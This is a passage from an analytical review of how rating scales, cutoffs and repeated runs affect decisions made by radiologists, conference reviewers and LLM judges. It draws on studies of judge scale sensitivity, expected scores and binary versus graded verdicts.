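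*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) used 40,829 of the trial's readings to estimate what would happen if radiologists changed their threshold for recall. Radiologists recommended recall in 2.26% of these readings, and those recommendations included 5.8 cancers per 1,000 readings. Raising the recall rate by one percentage point would find an estimated 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings, or about one for every 34 extra recalls. Lowering it by one point would miss an estimated 0.65 more per 1,000, or about one for every 15 recalls avoided.

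Strict and lenient readers may differ systematically in how they rank cases by suspicion, not only in where they place the cut, but data from the English screening programme don't establish this. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that pairs of readers with high recall rates agreed less often than pairs with low ones. Different high-recall readers appeared to recall different additional women. If they had only lowered the cut on a shared ranking, they would have tended to add the same women. However, the additional women are probably borderline cases, where random noise has the most influence. Two readers who recall almost nobody are also bound to have high raw agreement, and Cohen's kappa showed no clear pattern.

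### Papers near the acceptance line

Academic conferences collect ratings from reviewers and then accept or reject each paper. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) examines a large machine-learning conference that received 2,425 papers and accepted 568. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity. A score of 3 meant that the paper was good enough for a poster, the ordinary form of acceptance, and reviewers were supposed to reserve scores of 3 or more for the top 30% of papers. Nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or higher, so describing the decision in the label did not make reviewers apply the intended cutoff.

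After submitting their reviews, but before the decisions came out, 2,189 reviewers also ranked the papers they had reviewed. The conference did not use these rankings. Shah and colleagues found that when a reviewer had ranked a pair of papers of which one was accepted and one rejected, the reviewer had preferred the rejected paper in 16–17% of pairs. This rose to 27–28% when they limited the analysis to all the accepted papers and the 568 rejected papers with the highest average scores (1,136 papers in total).

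Random noise would produce such a rise. Suppose a reviewer's impression of each paper includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer will put an accepted and a rejected paper in the wrong order 8% of the time if the accepted paper is better by 2, and 36% of the time if it is better by only 0.5. The smaller set leaves out the weakest rejected papers, which are the easiest to tell apart from accepted ones. If reviewers' pairs were spread evenly over the rejected papers, the disagreement rate in the omitted pairs was about 12%.

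The smaller set may also exaggerate the effect of being close to the acceptance threshold. Its rejected papers were chosen for their high scores, so they will include any paper that reviewers liked but the conference turned down for some other reason. Such a paper would add to the disagreement even if its scores were far above the usual threshold.

Other evidence does suggest that reviewers struggled near the acceptance line. Shah and colleagues checked whether two reviewers who had both read the same two papers preferred the same one. Among the top 30% of papers by average score, a group that included the acceptance line, reviewers agreed about as often as chance would predict. In another test, Shah and colleagues repeatedly resampled each paper's reviewers with replacement and accepted the papers with the highest scores. A notable share of papers were accepted in only about half the draws.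 The scores were also too coarse to separate many papers. On each of the four features, reviewers gave both papers in a pair the same score more than 30% of the time.

Other people made the final decisions, so none of this shows a reviewer's own judgements in conflict. Better evidence comes from a yes-or-no question that reviewers answered themselves. They could flag a "fatal flaw" in a paper, and in 349 cases, involving 176 reviewers, a reviewer ranked a flagged paper above one they had not flagged. Carelessness may explain some of these cases. Reviewers ranked the papers after a delay, but Shah and colleagues doubt that this explains every case, because the rankings otherwise matched the scores well. A reviewer's median score for each paper gave the same order as the ranking in about 90% of pairs.

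A reviewer could also have good reason to reach such a result. They might rate an original paper with a broken proof above a sound paper with nothing new in it. If the conference rejected every paper with a fatal flaw, that reviewer would reject the paper they rated higher and accept the other. However, the flag covers only one requirement for acceptance, so these cases show that direct verdicts could reverse the order of the ratings, but not how often they would.

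### Discussion, capacity and costs

A final decision can differ from a rating because the people making it had information the rater lacked. At NIPS, pairs of area chairs, senior researchers who oversaw the reviews, decided which papers to accept. They could read the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion. Reviewers changed their scores in 1,193 of 12,154 reviews after the authors replied, yet the decisions tended to agree with the reviewers who took part in the discussion. These reviewers' arguments may have influenced the decisions without changing any scores, although Shah and colleagues could not establish that they did.

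Discussion can overturn a correct recommendation. In the Dutch screening trial, van der Waal and colleagues found two readings in which a radiologist correctly recommended recall but the readers' consensus was against recall. Doctors diagnosed the cancers within the next two years.

In a discussion, people can also consider how items relate to one another. At the meeting on pelvic girdle pain, participants considered sexual functioning important but left it out because an outcome covering function and disability already included it. Someone rating one outcome at a time can't allow for such overlap. If a less important outcome is then accepted instead, the result looks like an order reversal even though nobody has changed their mind about either outcome.

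Limited capacity also makes the verdict on one item depend on the others. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues had their five radiologists read the same 200 cases twice more, first with a limit of 30 recalls and then with a limit of 20. Without a limit, the median radiologist recalled 50 cases. The median number of cancers found, out of 20, fell from 16 without a limit to 13 with the first limit and 11 with the second. Under a limit, a case suspicious enough for recall in the first session could lose its place to a more suspicious one. The sessions always came in the same order, so the limits may not explain the whole drop.

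The median area under the ROC curve also fell, from 0.84 without a limit to 0.75 with a limit of 20 recalls, which Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues interpret as worse performance. But each case that a radiologist no longer recalled lost its confidence score. At the strictest limit, each radiologist's area is within about 0.01 of the value calculated from recall decisions alone. The decline could therefore reflect a stricter threshold for recall and missing scores rather than poorer perception. The radiologist with the highest area without a limit had the lowest at the strictest limit, although the difference was due to finding nine cancers when the others found 11.

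The right cutoff for recall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies from place to place, as do cancer rates and the time between screens. The Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women, while two American studies that van der Waal and colleagues cite put the best rate at 12–14% and 7–9%. A Dutch and an American radiologist could therefore give a mammogram the same suspicion rating but make opposite recommendations, and each be right for their own programme.

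## How an LLM judge's ratings move with the scale and on repetition

Radiologists and conference reviewers remember cases, talk to colleagues and work under quotas, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a rating scale on their decisions. LLM judges are easier to test because each request starts afresh and a researcher can change only the scale in the prompt. Their scores change with the scale, but they also change when a researcher repeats the same request, and studies of scales have rarely separated the two effects.

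### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues asked five language models to score 1,700 sentences from American news articles for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting.

The 16 scales differed in three features. Some allowed only whole numbers and others allowed any number in the range. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half had zero in the middle, such as −2 to 2, and half had no negative numbers, such as 1 to 5. Jo and colleagues rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1, then compared the 40 pairs of scales that differed in only one feature. For each pair, they calculated how far a text's score moved on average, counting rises and falls alike, and how many texts moved between the bottom,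 middle and top thirds of the range.

| Feature changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or any number | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Zero in the middle or no negatives | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The kind of text mattered much more than the model. Between 29% and 40% of comments changed toxicity category, depending on the feature, compared with 13–15% of news sentences and 8–10% of film reviews. This is probably partly because most film reviews scored near one end of the scale and many news sentences scored near the middle, so a small change in score seldom moved them across a category boundary.

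Detailed marking criteria made little difference to how stable the scores were. In half the tests, the prompt included a rubric, and the model scored each feature in it before giving an overall score. The rubric for toxicity, for example, listed features such as insults, threats and profanity. Jo and colleagues reasoned that a rubric should make scores more stable if vague criteria caused the movement, but not if the cause was how models turn a judgement into a number. Neither measure of movement changed by more than 0.007 on average, which favours the second explanation. More reasoning also had little effect, reducing the average movement by between 0.006 and 0.016 in the three models that they tested at higher reasoning settings.

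The largest effect came from negative numbers on toxicity scales. When models could use any number in the range, they put 47–52% of comments in the top third of scales with zero in the middle, but 12–22% in the top third of scales without negatives. The prompt told them to give non-toxic comments the lowest score, but Jo and colleagues suspect that the models treated 0 as "not toxic". On a scale from −10 to 10, a non-toxic comment would then get 0, which rescales to 0.5, and a mildly toxic one might get 4, which rescales to 0.7 and falls in the top third.

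### What the fixed thirds conceal

A text can change category when the scale changes, even if the judge's underlying score for it stays the same. Suppose a judge has a fixed underlying score between 0 and 1 for each text and reports the nearest point on the scale. A three-point scale has points at 0, 0.5 and 1, so a score of 0.3 is reported as 0.5 and counts as "middle". On a five-point scale, the same score is reported as 0.25 and counts as "low". If the underlying scores are spread evenly, a quarter of all texts change category between these two scales.

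The table shows how much rounding alone would change the ratings if a judge switched from any number in the range to whole numbers, again assuming evenly spread impressions.

| Points on the whole-number scale | Impressions that count as "low" | Average movement | Texts that change category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 0.25 | 0.125 | 17% |
| 5 | below 0.375 | 0.063 | 8% |
| 11 | below 0.35 | 0.025 | 3% |
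| 21 | below 0.325 | 0.013 | 2% |

For this switch, Jo and colleagues found an average movement of 0.146 on three-point scales, most of which rounding could explain. On 21-point scales, the movement was 0.078, about six times what rounding predicts. The share of texts that changed category stayed between 18% and 20% at every scale length, whereas rounding alone would have reduced it almost to zero as scales got longer. The rounding prediction is rough because real scores bunch at the midpoint and at whole numbers, but on long scales the observed movement exceeds it by too much for rounding to explain.

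The remaining movement could be a cut-point shift, random variation or a change in the order of the texts. Toxicity scores clearly shifted, as the share of comments in the top third of the scale grew from at most 22% to at least 47%, so at least a quarter of all comments must have moved up into it. If the comments kept their order, an analyst could undo this shift by moving the cut-point.

Jo and colleagues do not report how well the order held from one scale to another, but we can partly infer it from their comparison with human labels. For film reviews, the rank correlation between a model's scores and the human labels was between 0.87 and 0.95 for every model and scale. Two sets of scores that each correlate at 0.87 with the same labels must correlate with each other by at least 2 × 0.87² − 1, or 0.51, and the correlation is probably much higher. For toxicity, the task where scores moved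 most, the correlations with human labels were only 0.24 to 0.38, which is too low to show whether the order held.

Random variation is also hard to rule out, because the study has no comparison between two runs on the same scale. A researcher could separate the three effects by scoring every text twice on each scale, then adjusting the cutoffs on one scale until its categories matched those on another as closely as possible. If more mismatches remained than occurred between two runs on one scale, the excess would probably come from order reversals or from a scale too coarse to separate the texts.

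### Why two comparisons with people favour different scales

Two studies reached different answers about which scale brings an LLM judge closest to human raters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found smaller errors on scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on seven-point scales.

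| | Li and colleagues | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' scales | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100 | 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1, 0–100 |
| Fractions | on every scale | only on 0–1 |
| People's scales | the same as the judges' | 1–7 only |
| Material | 150 items from six benchmarks | 1,022 sentences, for sentiment or toxicity |
| Measure | intraclass correlation | average error in points, rescaled to 1–7 |

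Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score every item on all three scales. They averaged each group's scores, then measured absolute agreement between the two averages. The intraclass correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so 0–5 was no coarser than 0–100, and this result is not evidence that judges do better with fewer options.

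The students also changed scales, so they may have caused some of the dip at 0–10. The reliability of the six men's average score fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the six women's stayed at 0.93 and the models' rose slightly. Agreement with the models fell by 0.088 for the men and by 0.026 for the women, so a few people's difficulties with one scale could explain much of the difference.

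The best scale also varied by task. The 0–5 scale was best on four benchmarks, but 0–100 was best for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and 0–10 was best for chatbot conversations. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items to the comparison. Li and colleagues also tested two judges at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On the 0–100 scale, one judge's agreement with the students ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a wider gap than that between the best and worst scales in the main result. A single judge's agreement varies more than an average over six judges, but this variation is still a reason for caution about the 0–5 scale's lead of 0.013 over the 0–100 scale.

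Their comparison of each model with itself is more informative about the scales. On judgements of toxicity and moral choices, a model's scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of about 0.95 after rescaling. For chatbot conversations, the average was 0.74, and for one small model, Mistral 7B, the correlation was only 0.48. Scores seem to depend more on the scale when the criteria are open-ended. However, these judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the inconsistency would have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

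Vaugrante and Hagendorff used human ratings from 1 to 7 throughout, averaged over 10 people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. They tried every combination of ten models, four scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. The average errors for each scale were:

| Judge's scale | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0–100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1–7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

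Much of the finer scales' advantage is probably that they require less rounding. If people's average rating of a sentence is 4.4, a judge limited to whole numbers must miss it by at least 0.4. If a judge's errors on the two finer scales are normally distributed, with an average size of 0.325 for sentiment and 0.55 for toxicity, rounding to the nearest whole number would raise those averages to about 0.40 and 0.60, almost exactly the errors on the 1–7 scale. The judges may therefore have assessed the sentences no better on the finer scales.

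Rounding a judge's impression to the nearest whole number never changes the verdict when the cutoff is halfway between two whole numbers. For example, an impression of 3.6 rounds to 4, and both are above a cutoff of 3.5. With such a cutoff, a finer scale could reduce the average error without changing any verdict.

Rounding can't explain why the error for toxicity is much larger on the −3 to 3 scale than on the 1–7 scale, because both have seven points. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, much like Jo and colleagues, think that judges read the zero as "neutral". Among the other scales, changing the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points.

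More detailed prompts reduced the problem in this study, although rubrics had made no difference to Jo and colleagues' results. The longest prompts defined individual points on the scale and gave scored examples. The rubrics described what to look for in a text, which helps less when the judge puts "not toxic" in the wrong place on the scale. The two studies differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

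Changing the scale can also change which judge looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models closest to human ratings of sentiment on both seven-point scales, but ranked between eighth and tenth of ten on the 0–100 scale. All the models were close to the human ratings, so very small differences decided their ranks.

The measure of agreement can affect conclusions as much as the scale does. In Li and colleagues' results for the 0–5 scale, the judges' average scores differed from the students' by 10% of the range for summaries and 13% for toxicity, so by this measure the judges did better on summaries. But the intraclass correlation was 0.58 for summaries and 0.86 for toxicity. The correlation compares errors with the differences between items, so it can be low even when errors are small if the items are similar. The low correlation matters to a team whose accept-or-reject cutoff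 falls in the middle of a group of similar summaries, because small errors will put many of them on the wrong side.

### Separating a judge's thresholds from its view of quality

Neither the intraclass correlation nor the average error shows whether a judge has moved its thresholds or reordered the items. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by fitting a graded response model, a cumulative model that also allows ratings to change more or less sharply with latent quality.

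Each judge scored the same items with the original prompt and three variants, which had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The fitted model gives each version its own thresholds but keeps an item's latent quality the same across all four. If typing errors make a judge stricter, the model can represent this directly as a cut-point shift, with higher thresholds and unchanged estimates of quality.

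Choi and colleagues also compared three-, five- and seven-point scales for judging conversations. They calculated reliability as the share of variance in estimated quality that is not estimation error. When seven models judged how natural a conversation was, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on the three-point scale, 0.91 to 0.95 on the five-point scale and 0.81 to 0.95 on the seven-point scale. Most of the gain came between three points and five, as in the calculations of how much variance short scales keep. A judge that gives the same mistaken ratings in response to four nearly identical prompts will also look reliable, so high reliability here does not mean that the judge is right.

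Longer scales did little to make the judges less sensitive to small changes in wording. Choi and colleagues measured how much the spread of quality within each rating varied between prompts, and set 10% as the acceptable limit. They tested seven models on three aspects of conversation. Of the 21 combinations of model and aspect, none met the limit on the three-point scale and three met it on the five-point scale.

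Choi and colleagues then compared the judges' estimates of quality with human scores. For summary coherence, every judge's median estimate rose with the human score, but at different rates. They call this a calibration mismatch, meaning that judges and people measure the same quality but use the scale differently. For one set of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. They call this a validity gap, and no cutoff on the judge's ratings could correct it.

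The distinction resembles the one between a cut-point shift and an order reversal, but it applies to medians, so individual items can still be in the wrong order when the medians rise together. Across the text tasks, judges' ratings and human scores correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5, which is low enough to allow many reversals among individual items.

Comparing the method's estimates of quality would also miss a uniform difference in leniency between judges. Choi and colleagues fit the model to each judge separately and assume in advance that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one judge gave every item exactly one point more than another, the two would therefore have the same estimates of quality but different thresholds. Choi and colleagues avoid comparing thresholds because some judges never use the lowest ratings, which leaves no data for estimating the thresholds between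 those ratings. Detecting a cut-point shift still requires examining the thresholds near the cut, where there may be enough ratings.

### Asking the same question again

An LLM judge can also give the same item a different rating on a second run, even when the scale and the wording stay the same. This can happen because a language model produces a probability for each possible next word or number, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

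In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three LLM judges three times each on identical prompts. The judges classified summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with an article, and picked the better of two chatbot conversations, with ties allowed. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs. It also compares the judges' average accuracy across consistent and inconsistent summaries, with each group weighted equally, when using one run, a majority vote of three runs, or no random sampling.

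| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs of conversations. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 rated summaries from 1 to 5, their ratings agreed well across runs for coherence and factual consistency but poorly for fluency. This may partly be because the summaries varied little in fluency. If nearly every summary is fluent, chance agreement is high, and a few changed ratings are enough to produce a low alpha.

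A judge with sampling turned off seems to be about as accurate as a single run with sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it is less accurate, but the drops were no larger than one standard deviation of the single-run results. A majority vote removes some of the errors that vary between runs, whereas a judge without sampling gives the same answer every time, even when it is wrong.

Ratings of single responses can be just as unsteady. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 judges to rate the preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The steadiest judges gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, and some others only 40–50%. If a judge gives its usual rating 75% of the time and one neighbouring rating otherwise, two runs will match only 63% of the time. A mismatch changes the accept-or-reject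 verdict only if the cutoff lies between the two ratings.

These judges are all older than the ones Jo and colleagues tested, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much of the movement between their 16 scales was random. But the figures do make it unsafe to assume that none of it was.

### Ties that become reversals

Girrbach and colleagues also found that judges gave most responses high ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most responses look strong when a judge sees them one at a time. When ratings cluster like this, a small change in the acceptance threshold can change the verdict on many responses, and a judge whose ratings vary between 7 and 8 will have the same effect even if the threshold stays fixed.

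When ratings bunch together, many pairs of responses tie. Girrbach and colleagues report how often the response that GPT-4 preferred had a higher rating than the other, and how often it had a higher or equal one. The difference between these figures is the share of ties. In the remaining pairs, the response that GPT-4 preferred had the lower rating.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tied | Rejected response higher |
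|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 1–5 | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% |
| | 1–10 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

Doubling the number of points on the scale reduced ties for all four judges but increased reversals. For Llama, the share of ties fell by about 15 percentage points. The preferred response was now rated higher in 11 of those points and the rejected one in four, so the longer scale had revealed real differences that the shorter one hid. For InternLM, ties fell by 35 percentage points, but slightly more of them broke in favour of the rejected response than the preferred one, which is no better than chance. The value of a longer scale therefore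 depends on whether the judge can tell the responses apart.

In most of these reversals, GPT-4 chose between the responses and another model rated them, so the reversals may reflect different opinions about quality as well as different kinds of question. To show that a single model's ratings and choices are inconsistent, a researcher would need to collect both from the same model, several times each, and check that its ratings conflict with its choices more often than its repeated ratings conflict with each other.

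### From a printed number to an expected score

A printed rating leaves out information about how close the judge came to printing something else. Girrbach and colleagues recover it by prompting the judge to output only a number. They then read the probability that the model assigns to each rating, multiply each rating by its probability and add the results:

expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + N × p(N)

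This assumes that the probabilities of the N ratings add up to 1. If the model gives some probability to other words, an analyst can divide the result by the total probability of the ratings. The expected score is the average that a very large number of runs at a temperature of 1 would produce, but calculating it takes only one run and gives the same result every time.

The difference matters most near a cut-point. In this example, a judge rates three outputs on a five-point scale, and a rating of 4 or more counts as "accept".

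| Output | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely rating | Expected score | Chance of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 4 | 3.52 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.58 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 4 | 3.90 | 0.90 |

If the program always prints the most likely rating, the team accepts A and C and rejects B. If it samples a rating instead, A's chance of acceptance is close to 50%, so two runs will disagree about A about half the time. The most likely rating makes A's acceptance look as secure as C's, although a tiny change in the prompt could get A rejected.

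If expected scores replace printed ratings, the cut has to move too. Keeping it at 4 would reject all three outputs, including C, which the judge would rate 4 in nine runs out of ten. When the judge's probability is split between 3 and 4, the most likely rating becomes 4 once the expected score passes 3.5, so 3.5 is a more natural starting point for the cut. The problem is worse at the top of the scale, because an expected score can reach 5 only if the judge puts all its probability on 5.

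Expected scores can also change the order of outputs. B has a higher expected score than A because it has a small chance of a 5, but it is less likely than A to receive an acceptable rating. The most likely ratings lead to accepting A and rejecting B, but no cutoff on the expected score can do that. The expected score also averages the category numbers, so it treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

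For an accept-or-reject decision, it makes more sense to add up the probabilities of all the ratings at or above the cut. The last column of the table shows this sum, which doesn't depend on the distances between categories. A team could accept outputs when the sum is above one half, or set a higher threshold if accepting a bad output is worse than rejecting a good one. It would still have to check the results against human verdicts, because a judge that assigns a probability of 0.9 to ratings of 4 or more may not be right 90% of the time.

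Girrbach and colleagues tested expected scores on ranking and rating, which are less demanding than placing outputs on the correct side of a cutoff. For choosing the better of two responses, expected scores and the probability of a "yes" to a direct question generally matched or beat printed ratings from 1 to 10, improving average accuracy by up to five percentage points. Expected scores and printed ratings correlated about equally well with ratings from people or GPT-4, at about 0.6 for the strongest judges. So the main benefit was in separating responses that would otherwise have tied.

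The method works only if the judge's probabilities are informative. Expected scores worked poorly for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus-v2, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the instruction to output only a number. For these judges, Girrbach and colleagues got better results by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. This requires access to the model and examples with known preferences.

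The probabilities are also easy to misread. Some models split numbers into single digits, so on a scale from 1 to 10 the first digit of a 10 looks the same as a 1. An analyst who reads only that digit's probability will count some of the judge's best ratings as its worst. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may nearly settle the rating before the judge gives a number. The probabilities then describe only the uncertainty left after one line of reasoning, and another run might reason differently and reach another rating. With such a judge, a team can estimate the chance of acceptance only by running the whole judgement several times and counting how often the rating reaches the cut.

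## LLM judges asked for a verdict instead of a rating

A team that only needs to accept or reject outputs can skip the rating and ask an LLM judge for a verdict. The team doesn't have to choose a cut-point, but it also doesn't know how good an output must be for the judge to accept it. Few researchers have asked the same judges for both kinds of answer about the same items. Some comparisons of "binary" and "graded" judging only merge the judges' existing ratings into two categories.

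### Search results judged both ways

The closest test comes from research on search engines. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used passages from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC Deep Learning, a test of search systems in which trained assessors grade how well each passage meets a searcher's need. The grades are 0 ("non-relevant"), 1 ("related"), 2 ("highly relevant") and 3 ("perfectly relevant"). By TREC's convention, only passages graded 2 or 3 count as relevant. Four small open-weight models graded the passages on this scale and also labelled them "relevant" or "non-relevant". The table shows how often each model's answer was higher than the assessors'.

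| Judge | Direct verdict too high, 2019 | 2020 | Four-level grade too high, 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.8% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 18.6% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 22.3% | 54.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.6% | 23.4% | 47.0% | 44.6% |

The direct verdicts look much better than the four-level grades, and Yu and colleagues conclude that over-rating is less pronounced in binary judgements. But a grade can be too high without changing the verdict. If grades of 2 or higher count as acceptance, a judge who gives a 1 to a passage that deserves a 0, or a 3 to one that deserves a 2, still reaches the right verdict. When Yu and colleagues converted the grades to verdicts this way, the resulting verdicts wrongly accepted fewer passages than the direct ones did, though the paper gives no figure for the difference.

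The direct question therefore seems to have set a lower standard than the cut at 2, and the labels may explain why. A judge using the four grades can call a passage "related" if it is on topic but doesn't answer the query. With only two options, the judge must choose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", and "relevant" is the closer word. Andrich expected something similar when he argued that a category's meaning depends on its neighbours. If this explanation is right, a cut at 1 should reproduce the direct verdicts better than a cut at 2. Anyone with both sets of labels could check this passage by passage.

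The verdicts derived from grades may have included fewer wrong acceptances because they were more accurate, or only because they were stricter. Yu and colleagues do not report how many relevant passages these verdicts rejected, so it is unclear which explanation is right. For the rater in the earlier ROC example, raising the cut from 3 to 4 lowered the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points, but it lowered the hit rate by just as much.

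For the direct verdicts, we can work out both rates from the published error rates and kappas. The assessors accepted about 27% of the 2019 passages, while Gemma accepted 61% and Qwen3 42%. Llama and Qwen3 accepted similar shares of the irrelevant passages, 26% and 28%, but Llama accepted only 59% of the relevant ones, compared with 77% for Qwen3. A different cutoff would not close that gap, because Llama was worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

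A second experiment suggests that the models rarely reversed the order of the grades. The models had to choose the more relevant of two passages with different grades, and each pair was presented in both orders. They chose the lower-graded passage both times in 4–10% of pairs. In another 24–45% of pairs, their choice changed when the passages swapped places, so the models often couldn't distinguish the two by relevance.

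Some passages did cause reversals. Yu and colleagues added a single sentence to passages that both the assessors and the models had labelled non-relevant. When the sentence answered the query without using its words, most models gave the passage a 1 or a 2. When it only repeated the query, Gemma gave most passages a 3. Any cutoff that accepts the passages containing an answer would then also accept most of those without one. Mistral and Qwen3 made this mistake much less often.

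If a judge that gives grades is too lenient, a team can raise the cutoff for acceptance from 2 to 3. If the judge gives direct verdicts, the team could accept only outputs that it labels "relevant" with very high probability. That would have achieved little here, because all four models gave their chosen label an average probability above 95% even when the label was wrong.

### Three levels merged into two

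*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests deep research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long reports. It contains 101 research questions, with 20 to 43 criteria for each. Three LLM judges decided whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion, and nine human experts did the same.

Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of the category that were correct with the share of the experts' uses that the judge matched. Macro F1 averages these scores over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Macro F1 was 0.53–0.57 with three levels and 0.72–0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

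But to get two levels, they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The only grading prompt they publish offers all three levels, so the judges do not appear to have answered a separate yes-or-no question. Similarly, Warrens merged categories in the pathologists' existing ratings, which raised agreement without any new judgements.

Much of the gain comes from having fewer categories. A judge that assigns verdicts at random, using each category as often as the experts do, will have a macro F1 of about 1/3 with three categories and 1/2 with two, however common each category is. The score from guessing therefore rises by 0.17, while the judges' average rose by 0.19, from 0.55 to 0.73. The judges were not guessing, so the first figure can't simply be subtracted from the second. Rescaling the scores as kappa does is a fairer way to allow for chance. It gives 0.32 for three categories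 and 0.46 for two, so some of the improvement remains.

The increase comes from the lower two categories. Merging them cannot change the F1 for "satisfied", because the same verdicts count as "satisfied" before and after. If that F1 was 0.80, for example, the other two categories must have averaged about 0.42, and the merged category must have scored about 0.66. The judges and experts found it hard to agree on whether a failure was partial or complete, and the two-level score drops that distinction. This does not show whether a direct question would have produced better verdicts.

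The number of levels did not change how the agents ranked. Google's agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without, OpenAI's 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's 56.6% and 48.7%. The wording of the criteria had a larger effect, this time on agreement. Adding a few examples to each criterion raised two-level agreement by one to three points. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points, which would cancel the gain from merging levels.

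### Who benefits from a half mark

Merging the middle level can also change which judge looks best. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess AI agents' plans, each a list of calls to software tools, such as one that scores a bank transaction for signs of fraud. The judges gave a verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four aspects, including the choice of tools and the order of the calls. A program compared the plan with a known correct one and gave a score between 0 and 1. The judge's score for each verdict was 1 minus the difference between the verdict and the program's score.

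Verma and colleagues then changed each 0.5 verdict to 0 if the program's score was below 0.5 and to 1 otherwise. The new ranking of the judges was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.03. However, this method counts every 0.5 as correct, which, as they point out, rewards judges for hedging.

The last two columns of the table give results under two other rules, calculated from the published figures. One rule leaves out the 0.5 verdicts, and the other counts them all as wrong.

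| Judge | Three levels | Share of 0.5 verdicts | 0.5 counted as right | 0.5 left out | 0.5 counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 87.6 | 15.2% | 94.7 | 93.8 | 79.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | 14.0% | 95.4 | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4 | 18.6% | 94.7 | 93.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8 | 28.2% | 96.6 | 95.3 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0 | 26.5% | 97.0 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7 | 12.2% | 90.0 | 88.6 | 77.8 |

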